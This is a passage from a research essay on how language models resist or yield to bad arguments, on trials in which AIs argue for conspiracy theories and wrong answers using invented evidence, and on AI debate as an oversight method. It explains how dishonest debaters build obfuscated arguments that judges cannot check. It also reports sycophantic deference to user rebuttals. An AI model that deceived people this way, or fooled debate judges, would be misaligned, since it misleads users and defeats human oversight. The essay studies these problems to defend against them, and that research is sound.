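All seven models ran with their reasoning modes off, to make them comparable, so the flip rates describe models that responded to an argument with little or no reasoning beforehand. Ku's results suggest that this matters, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 both got worse at logical reasoning with their reasoning modes off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 might well flip less than 23% of the time, though the extra reasoning might also lead it more firmly to the wrong answer.

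They also don't measure whether a model changes its mind when it should. A model that never changed its mind would have a flip rate of zero, but no argument could correct it. Nikeghbal and colleagues note that they did not test whether arguments for the right answer would correct a model that started out wrong.

Two models that each accept 20% of the arguments for wrong answers would look identical in the table above, even if they differed in how often they accept arguments for right ones. If one also accepts 20% of the arguments for right answers, its acceptance of an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the answer is right. If the other accepts 90% of them, the ratio is 4.5, and its acceptance should move someone from even odds to 82% confidence that the answer is right. Trouche and colleagues did measure both acceptance rates in people.

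A flip rate also doesn't separate all-purpose arguments from other bad ones. An argument for a wrong answer in physics might misapply a real formula, or it might rely on the claim that the obvious answer is usually a trap, which would apply equally to any obvious answer. If either argument changes the model's answer, it counts as one flip. A model could be very good at rejecting the second kind and still have a high flip rate because it is often persuaded by the first.

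### Swapping the arguments

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tests whether the content of an argument matters by replacing it with an argument about something else. Cisneros-Velarde wrote 30 contentious questions about politics, history and religion, each with three to seven simple arguments for one side. Five models answered every question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without, and he recorded the majority answer.

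The arguments usually had a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions without them and 43% with them. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the share rose from 13% to 60%. Most of the effect disappeared when Cisneros-Velarde instead gave the models arguments that belonged to a different question. Llama 3.3 70B's share of yes answers fell by about 37 points, to slightly below its level without any arguments.

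This reverses the usual substitution test by keeping the question the same and changing the argument. The borrowed arguments mostly failed, which is good evidence that these models respond to content. If models gave in to anything that looked like an argument, as people at the photocopier supposedly did to anything that looked like a reason, the borrowed arguments should have worked too.

A model's rejection of borrowed arguments is weaker evidence that it would recognise an all-purpose argument. An argument about a different war or religion is obviously irrelevant, whereas a good all-purpose argument always seems to be on topic. For example, "The critics of this policy have never offered a workable alternative" fits any policy. A model could reject every borrowed argument in this experiment and still accept that one. The questions also have no agreed answers, so a model that changed its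 answer may have done so for decent reasons.

The way Cisneros-Velarde worded the question sometimes mattered more than the arguments did. When he stated the view and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, they almost always stayed neutral, with or without arguments. When he asked whether they agreed or disagreed, their answers shifted again. He also told the models that they had already agreed with each argument in turn. This made Gemma 3 4B much more likely to say "I agree" than a plain list of the same arguments did (40% of questions compared with 10%), but it had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B (17% compared with 57%). A model's supposed past opinions influence its answers, as in the flip-rate experiment, but not always in the same direction.

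### "Are you sure?"

Philippe Laban and colleagues, whose work Nikeghbal and colleagues discuss, found that models changed many of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", a challenge that contains no argument. Later researchers got similar results by repeating the challenge or adding misleading keywords.

The question "Are you sure?" can be asked of any answer, right or wrong. An experimenter who asks it every time gives the model no information about whether its answer is correct, so a model that reasoned well would change its answer only if it found a mistake on rechecking. Outside experiments, the question is slightly informative, because people are more likely to ask it when an answer looks wrong to them. A model trained on human conversations may have learned this pattern, but it cannot tell whether the question comes from a user who doubts the answer, a user who dislikes it,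 or an experimenter.

Nikeghbal and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this kind of social pressure and isolate the effect of the argument. They removed most of it, since no user says "I think you're wrong". But the model still sees that there is a case for another choice and then has to answer the same question again, which in most conversations suggests that the first answer was wrong. A cleaner comparison would keep everything else the same but show some models a specific argument and others a sentence that suits any option, such as "many people overlook the other possibilities here". If the flip rates were similar, the models would be responding to the challenge itself and hardly at all to the reasons.

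### Why recognising a flaw is different from resisting it

The exam scores and the flip rates are hard to reconcile with a single ability to see through bad arguments. With reasoning off in both models, GPT-5 gets 95% of LSAT logical reasoning questions right, while its successor GPT-5.1 gives up nearly a quarter of its right answers when it reads a bad argument. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in subject and difficulty, but a 2025 experiment by Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found a similar gap when the competing answers stayed the same.

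Researchers presented models with two conflicting answers in two ways. In one, the model saw both answers side by side and had to say which was better. In the other, the model had given one answer and the user offered the other as a rebuttal. Models often picked the correct answer in the side-by-side comparison but deferred to the wrong one when a user raised it as an objection. The conversational setting caused this deference, rather than an inability to tell which answer was better.

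Training is a plausible cause. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and some researchers whose work Nikeghbal and colleagues review argue that these ratings can reward a model for being agreeable. If so, a model would look for something to agree with when a user objects, but look for the flaw when an exam question presents an argument. The format may matter too, because a rebuttal's weaknesses are easier to see when the opposing argument is beside it than when the rebuttal comes last in a conversation.

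Kim and Khashabi also reported that more detailed rebuttals were more persuasive, even when wrong. In *Who Flips?*, this held clearly only for the two smaller Qwen models, and the three steadiest models flipped slightly less often as the arguments got longer, though that could be chance. A stronger model may use the extra sentences to find the mistake, while a weaker one may treat them as more support. The rebuttals in Kim and Khashabi's experiment also came from a user, whose long reply may suggest confidence or expertise, while the reasoning in *Who Flips?* was anonymous.

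If the problem lies in the conversation, a developer can avoid part of it without improving the model's logic. The developer could show a fresh copy of the model the user's objection and the original answer, without saying who wrote which. This is closer to how models judge debates, where the judge sees both sides from the start. The developer could also instruct the copy to apply the objection to a claim it knows to be true. That would turn the task back into something like a match-flaws question, which current models can answer.

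## Trials of AI persuasion on true and false claims

A flip rate measures how often arguments for wrong answers succeed, but not how often arguments for right answers do. Many trials of AI persuasion on people test only arguments for true claims. They show that a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, but the same chatbot might have talked them into it just as easily.

### Why the AI has to argue both sides

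To test whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, researchers have to randomly assign it to argue the true side to some people and the false side to others, then compare how much each group changes its views. Without random assignment, a difference between the groups could come from the topics or the people instead.

The comparison also has to account for people's initial beliefs. If 70 out of 100 people already know the answer to a quiz question, a perfect persuader can win over only 30 people to the true answer, but 70 to the false one. Yet without any persuasion, 70 people will agree with the true answer and 30 with the false one.

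### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, dealt with this by asking each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept 3,996 Americans who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a text chat. Except in the version that required accurate arguments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. These are the average changes in belief:

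| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The data for the first version of GPT-4o rule out an average advantage for the truth of more than about one point. The newer models differ from each other, but not in a consistent direction. The exception is GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14 points.

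Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The newer models showed the same pattern.

Arguing for the truth also had a larger effect than arguing against it on what people said they would post online. The share of participants who would publicly post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, and rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after they heard arguments for it. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, although these were only mock posts.

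Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because before leaving, every participant who had heard arguments for a theory talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction within minutes from a source that has the full transcript of what the first AI said.

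### Arguing for right and wrong quiz answers

Quiz questions make it easier to tell which side of an argument is true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; Philipp Schoenegger was first author of an earlier version) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions about trivia, common misconceptions and future events. Some took the quiz alone, while the others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right or wrong answer.

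People went along with Claude on 89% of the questions where it argued for the right answer and 46% of those where it argued for the wrong one. This looks like a large advantage for the truth, but people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% right. Compared with them, the persuaders changed accuracy as follows:

| | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
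| Paid humans | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, truthful persuasion raised scores by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered them by 17.5. Deception therefore hurt scores at least as much as truthful persuasion helped them. Someone who had Claude argue for the correct answer half the time would average about 69%, no better than taking the quiz alone.

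These results can also be compared with the largest change possible in each direction. An honest Claude could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points and achieved 41% of that, while a deceptive Claude could lower it by at most 70.2 points and achieved 22%. By this measure, honest persuasion was more effective. But much of that advantage may come from people keeping answers they already knew, which would not help anyone who needs the AI's advice.

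A newer trial supports this explanation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with just over 1,000 people and 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. An adviser then argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the last.

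In 677 conversations, the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier record could not reveal which side it was on. It won 81% of these when it argued for the truth and 71% when it did not. A win therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which would raise an onlooker's confidence that the AI was right from 50% to 53%.

The advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. It was about 1 percentage point among those who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident, nearly all because people who were confident and correct were hard to shift. Confidence made people who were wrong only slightly harder to shift by comparison. It is also a poor guide to who is right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

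Some of the true side's advantage came from the models conceding when they were assigned the false side. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, so on day 9 it is half as big as on day 10. The AI abandoned its position in 54% of conversations when told to argue for day 5. Across all the questions, it conceded in 8% of the conversations where it had the false side and in only one of the 1,467 where it had the true side. When Jones and colleagues removed the concessions from the 677 conversations, the overall advantage became slightly too small to distinguish from chance.

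Human advisers in the last experiment won 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. Better persuaders may depend less on the truth, but the experiment was too small to establish that the truth made less difference to GPT-5's success than to the humans'. Neither quiz study checked whether people still believed the wrong answers later.

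### More claims, and less accurate ones

The content of the AI's messages may explain why their truth has so little effect on how well they persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

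Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups the researchers could identify, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all setups.

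Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that lying does not make a model more persuasive. They told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A more useful result is that, after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that making more inaccurate ones helped. A model told to supply lots of evidence may run out of good evidence and then add inaccurate claims. The conspiracy trial is also consistent with the view that inaccuracy itself does not persuade, since Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro when promoting theories and raised belief more.

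Training models to persuade does not always make them less accurate. Training open models on examples of successful conversations made their claims more accurate, with no detectable change in how persuasive they were. But another method, which picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters, professional fundraisers and every other group of people they tested. When they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion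 better than the number of accurate claims did.

These political studies also followed people for longer. In the first, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the second, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Because most political positions are not simply true or false, neither study assigned the AI to true and false sides. Their results therefore don't show whether false beliefs fade faster than true ones.

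### False facts and all-purpose templates

An AI promoting the false theory that aircraft trails contain chemicals for controlling people might say that the lack of official records only shows how well the government has hidden the evidence. The same argument would work for any secret plot, including one the listener has just made up, so it fails the substitution test.

Now suppose the AI falsely says that a laboratory found the chemicals in rainwater under flight paths. If the result were real, it would be some evidence for the theory but none for a faked Moon landing. The reasoning is specific to its conclusion, as good reasoning should be, so a parallel argument won't expose the false claim. The listener has to check whether the laboratory found the chemicals.

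The trials suggest that specific falsehoods matter more than empty templates when these models argue for false claims, though none compared the two directly. The best evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who used a language model to code 14 features of every conversation and checked its coding against their own. AIs arguing for a false answer made false statements in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% for AIs arguing for a true one. They were also less likely to use mathematics or appeal to a general principle such as a scientific law.

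So the AI did not make the same argument on both sides. A persuader that is equally effective in both directions does not depend on the truth, but it may still use a different template for each.

In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had no conversation and saw only something close to an empty template, the message "The correct answer is" followed by the assigned answer. This message would fit any answer and gives no reason to believe it. Each participant's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always gave the wrong answer to it. The message alone persuaded 17% of the participants who saw it, so an assertion without reasons had some effect, but a conversation persuaded 42% of those who had one.

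The AI may have persuaded people with something other than facts. Conversations in which it flattered the participant in its first message were more likely to succeed, and flattery can be used to support any conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which also fit any claim, might explain a small part of Claude's advantage over humans. Both findings are correlations, and the second did not hold in the contest with the debaters, which the AI won while using fewer such words than they did.

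Large numbers of claims could also work like a template. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. If so, listeners are in effect reasoning that "there is so much evidence for this that it must be true". A model that can produce 37 claims for either side can use this same argument for both, even if every claim is specific.

The version of GPT-4o that was told to be accurate shows roughly how much persuasive effect remains without false facts. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not argue for it, and belief fell. In the rest, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues think it did this by *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Almost any large event has a few odd but true details, so an argument from such details to a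 secret plot often proves too much. But the instructions also required logical accuracy, so some of the lost effect may have come from dropping bad reasoning as well as false facts.

To measure how much of the persuasion came from templates, researchers would have to code for them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) comes close with a category for "emphasizing unknowns", since a remark that the full story isn't out yet would suit almost any breaking news. In a sample of 300 sentences, GPT-4o put 22% in this category, but a majority of human raters agreed with it on only half of those. Emphasising unknowns can also be reasonable when the facts are unknown, so even a reliable count would not show how many arguments were bad.

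Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in three countries. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people change their beliefs or decisions. Researchers could adapt this design to a list of templates, as long as they also had the model argue for both true and false claims.

### Whether people noticed weak reasoning

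People mostly did not notice false facts. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the arguments for their theory as stronger than those against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up (0.05).

People sometimes notice an adviser's errors and still follow its advice. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who were not told the right answers rated an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as less accurate than one that had been right four times. On the next question, they still followed the two about equally often, 89% of the time for the inaccurate adviser and 90% for the accurate one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% for the inaccurate adviser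 and 95% for the accurate one.

The paid quiz takers did a little better. Over the ten questions, they became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, with no detectable drop when it argued for a right one. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. They may have learned to distrust it from questions they knew the answers to.

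These results concern errors in general, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* comes closer to testing whether people notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. The researchers sorted GPT-3's explanations of news headlines by whether each one, if true, would establish the AI's verdict on the headline. One headline said that the television network Newsmax planned to expand. The AI's explanation was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump, which could be true whether or not the network planned to expand.

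People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation failed this test than when it passed, so readers seem to notice, to some extent, when a reason is irrelevant. However, the experiment used only 28 headlines, and there was no clear effect when the AI cast doubt on true headlines. An explanation can also fail the test without being all-purpose. Newsmax's support for Trump, for example, is irrelevant to most other headlines.

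## Why debate depends on exposing all-purpose arguments

In most of the persuasion trials, people heard a single persuader and had to find the faults in its case themselves. In debate, a second AI looks for those faults. It is as capable as the first and has an incentive to find them. Irving and colleagues hope that this makes lying harder than refuting a lie. A debater who defends a false answer has to support it with further claims, and at least one of these must be false or fail to support the answer. The opponent only has to point out that claim. If Irving and colleagues are right, honest debaters will win more often, and training AIs to win debates will also train them to be honest.

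Debate requires judges to be moved more by real flaws than by imaginary ones. If an objection sounds equally convincing against true and false claims, both debaters can use it, and the honest debater loses its advantage.

### Judging a long argument by one of its steps

Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they take. A judge can solve some problems alone. Others, like a large sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check, so the judge needs only one adviser to supply the answer. With two opposed advisers, a judge can settle questions whose full justification would be far too long to read.

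Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. There are 95 below and 73 above, so however she divides her 169, at least one of her two counts will be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check that one number. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won.

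With enough rounds, perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, which means any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the amount a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a roughly constant amount of reading.

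But Bob has to know which half is wrong. If the numbers had hundreds of digits, there would be too many primes for him to count. The theorem gets around this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, which is why Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any AI will solve the hardest problems of this kind, and expect AI's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned.

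The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters that have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. They found problems that the debaters could learn from a perfect judge after making *d* mistakes, but on which *k* wrong verdicts would lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. A trick that only occasionally fools the judge can therefore cause more mistakes than the number of times it works.

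### Moves that are open to both sides

One such trick is to plead ignorance. In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance when a question is too hard, but they point out that debate is useless if this works on every question. They would let Bob reply with an advantage of Bali that Alaska has nothing comparable to offset. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss a debater who answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent could not win by pointing this out.

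*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about scoring debates, considers a more general case in which every bad argument has a real refutation, but every argument, good or bad, also has a fake one that convinces the judge at first. In the essay's version of debate, a debater gains 1 point for a convincing refutation and loses 2 when the opponent produces one. If both debaters are honest, neither gains by starting to lie, because the other would refute the lie. But if the opponent might be dishonest, a true statement is as vulnerable to a convincing refutation as a false one, and training may settle on dishonest play instead.

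The essay's author later conceded to a reader that the problem is worse than this. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't distinguish two honest debaters from two dishonest ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far real judges are from this situation.

### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe early experiments from late 2019 in which people debated questions from a book of physics puzzles. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Their early, free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them,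 or ask new ones to change the subject. When the researchers made the debaters choose one claim and argue only about that, the dishonest debater changed what they said it meant.

In the ice cube puzzle, the water level stays the same when the floating cube melts. Suppose a debater argues that it falls, because "the cube takes up more room than the water it melts into". This is true of the whole cube, but part of it is above the surface, and the part below takes up exactly as much room as the melted water. The debater can mean the whole cube when defending the claim, and the submerged part when using it to support the answer.

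Cross-examination is meant to stop this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant and quote its reply to the judge. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which meaning will turn out to be convenient. If it says "the whole cube", the claim is true but doesn't support the answer. If it says "the submerged part", the claim is false. The opponent can also question several copies and show the judge any contradictions. (Nobody can copy a person, so one version for human debaters had a teammate answer after seeing only the earlier part of the debate.)

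A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that a liar is easier to beat when it has to commit to a story. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a third program, the judge. The honest program won 89% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74% of the time when the liar did not have to.

Cross-examination catches evasions that depend on saying different things at different times, but not a debater who commits to every detail, answers consistently, and doesn't know which detail is false.

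### How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often produce obfuscated arguments for the physics puzzles. An obfuscated argument contains a few fatal errors, perhaps only one, that neither debater can locate. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then supports it with further subclaims of the same kind, and so on.

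Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, which is easier to follow with a jar of coins that nobody has counted. Someone who wants to prove that Lisbon is in Italy makes two claims:

1. The number of coins is even.
2. If the number of coins is even, then Lisbon is in Italy.

Together these two claims imply the conclusion. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the number is even, the second claim is false, and if it is odd, the first one is. Exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without counting the coins. The speaker can use more jars to split each claim into two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

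The jar example would fool nobody, because coins have nothing to do with Lisbon. But uncertain subclaims about forces and volumes look like a normal part of an argument about floating ice.

Checking a sample of the claims does not help much. A judge who checks 50 of the 1,024 at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. A sound argument would always pass this check, and an argument with one false claim would pass 95% of the time, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in favour of the argument. A judge who started at even odds should then be 51% confident that the argument is sound.

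The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about any correct long argument, so the judge cannot tell from the claim alone whether it is true. The claim is a fully general counterargument against long arguments, and a judge who accepts it will reject all of them, including the correct ones. The team's earlier rules instead treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, so a well-built obfuscated argument would win.

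Honest arguments about the puzzles were long enough for this to matter. Barnes and Christiano show two partly written-out arguments, one that already had about 30 claims and another that had more than 20. In one of them, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

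A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that one approach is messier than another, which is hard to justify to a layperson. The same reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but nobody had tested this systematically. The evidence is therefore the experience of people who had worked hard to make debate succeed, which shows that the problem arises but not how often.

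### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose makers multiplied two large primes and kept them secret. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. When asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself, the honest debater says yes and cites such a test. The debater then proves in two steps that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test correctly identifies numbers that aren't prime.

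The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But always knowing which one would amount to finding the factors, and nobody was known to have done that when Barnes and Christiano wrote. If the honest debater replies only that one of the claims must be wrong, the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps in the honest proof.

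(Strictly, the honest debater can get past the first round. One of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. If X is above the square root, the first claim must be false, and otherwise the second must be. But the dishonest debater can then divide the numbers on one side of the square root, and the honest debater is stuck.)

The substitution test, which Barnes and Christiano did not apply to this argument, is easy to try with 91 in place of RSA-2048 and a cut-off of 10. The argument becomes "91 has no prime factor below 10 and none above 10, so it has none". But 91 is 7 times 13, so both premises are false. A debater can make these two claims about any number, prime or not, so making them about RSA-2048 is no evidence that they are true.

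The form of the argument is valid, though. If we apply it to 97, which is prime, both premises are true as long as we leave out 97 itself, and so is the conclusion. The argument about 91 fails because of its premises, and finding the fault in them does not reveal where the factors of RSA-2048 are. The substitution test therefore discredits the dishonest debater's strategy without finding the error in the argument about RSA-2048.

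The dishonest debater might reply that the cases differ, because anybody can see that 7 divides 91, while the opponent can't name a factor of RSA-2048. This reply has the same flaw as the argument about ghosts. The opponent couldn't name a factor whether or not there was one, so failing to name one is hardly any evidence that none exists.

The honest argument does better on the same check, because a reliable primality test reports that 97 is prime and nobody could use it to argue that 97 has smaller factors. Barnes and Christiano expected that judges could learn to recognise and ban the dishonest argument, and did not think this example would be a real problem for debate.

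The physics arguments are harder to test this way. The method of building them is all-purpose, but the judge sees only the thirty or so specific claims it produces about floating ice, and putting another puzzle into those claims would make them nonsense.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores what amounts to a substitution test within the debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in any of several ranges. The opponent multiplies two new primes and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater the same question about the product. If the copy says there are no factors, the opponent can reveal the primes and win. If it says it doesn't know, that casts doubt on the original claim to know.

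This works only if the opponent can invent a problem and its answer, and the problem looks just like the real one. For some problems, that is as hard as solving them. A reader also objected that the copy might really not know the factors of the new number, even if the debater knew the factors of the original. The reply was that the method needs some guarantee that the two problems are similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to state such a guarantee usefully.

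### Prover-estimator debate

A later proposal lets a debater object that there is a flaw somewhere, but makes the debater put numbers on it. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the two debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it down into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
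3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous one, and loses if she gets the direction wrong.
5. In the last round, the judge's own decision replaces Bob's new estimates. Apart from a small starting reward for Alice, which depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, everything follows from these bets, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

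Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain its smaller factor, and claims that all ten are empty. Bob, who thinks the number isn't prime, replies that exactly one of them contains the factor, with a 10% chance for each. To keep the debate to a single round, suppose the judge can look up the truth. If Alice bets that the chance for some range is lower than 10%, she gains 0.1 if the range is empty and loses 0.9 if it isn't. She can't tell the ranges apart, so she wins nine times out of ten but gains nothing on average, and Bob defeats her argument without having to find the flaw in it.

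Honest arguments need a property called *stability*, so that an opponent can't defeat every argument this way. In a stable argument, small errors in the subclaims don't affect the conclusion too much. An argument is stable with constant ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

An argument that rests on a majority of the evidence can be stable. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob therefore has to give each favourable study about a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. If the studies are sound, Alice can pick any of them and earn a good reward. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, however, Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that exactly one step is wrong, with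 a 1% chance for each, so ρ is 100. Even if every step is correct, Alice gains almost nothing by showing that his estimate for one of them was off by 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she can secure a certain average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob, using not too much more computing power than hers, that limits her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. So answering 70% of the questions correctly would earn her about 70% of the honest reward. The second guarantee holds even when her arguments are unstable, but it is an average over many questions, and she may still come out ahead on some. (An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The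 definition above comes from the corrected version of July 2026.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and they debate that one. If Alice is wrong about the 99 studies, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66 she calls favourable, so a random pick has a 26% chance of landing on one of those. Over three levels with a 1 in 4 chance at each, Bob catches her 1 time in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times gives him a 99% chance of catching her at least once, whereas an exhaustive check of the bottom level would cover 970,299 claims.

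This protocol's guarantees hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only the human judge's answers and not how the judge reaches them. Highly sensitive arguments therefore take a lot of work to check under any such protocol. Li and colleagues think it is natural to distrust an argument that would collapse if one piece of evidence changed, when every piece relies on fuzzy human judgment. That seems fair for social science, but correct mathematical proofs are often this fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and debate only the rest.

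### Does this solve the original problem?

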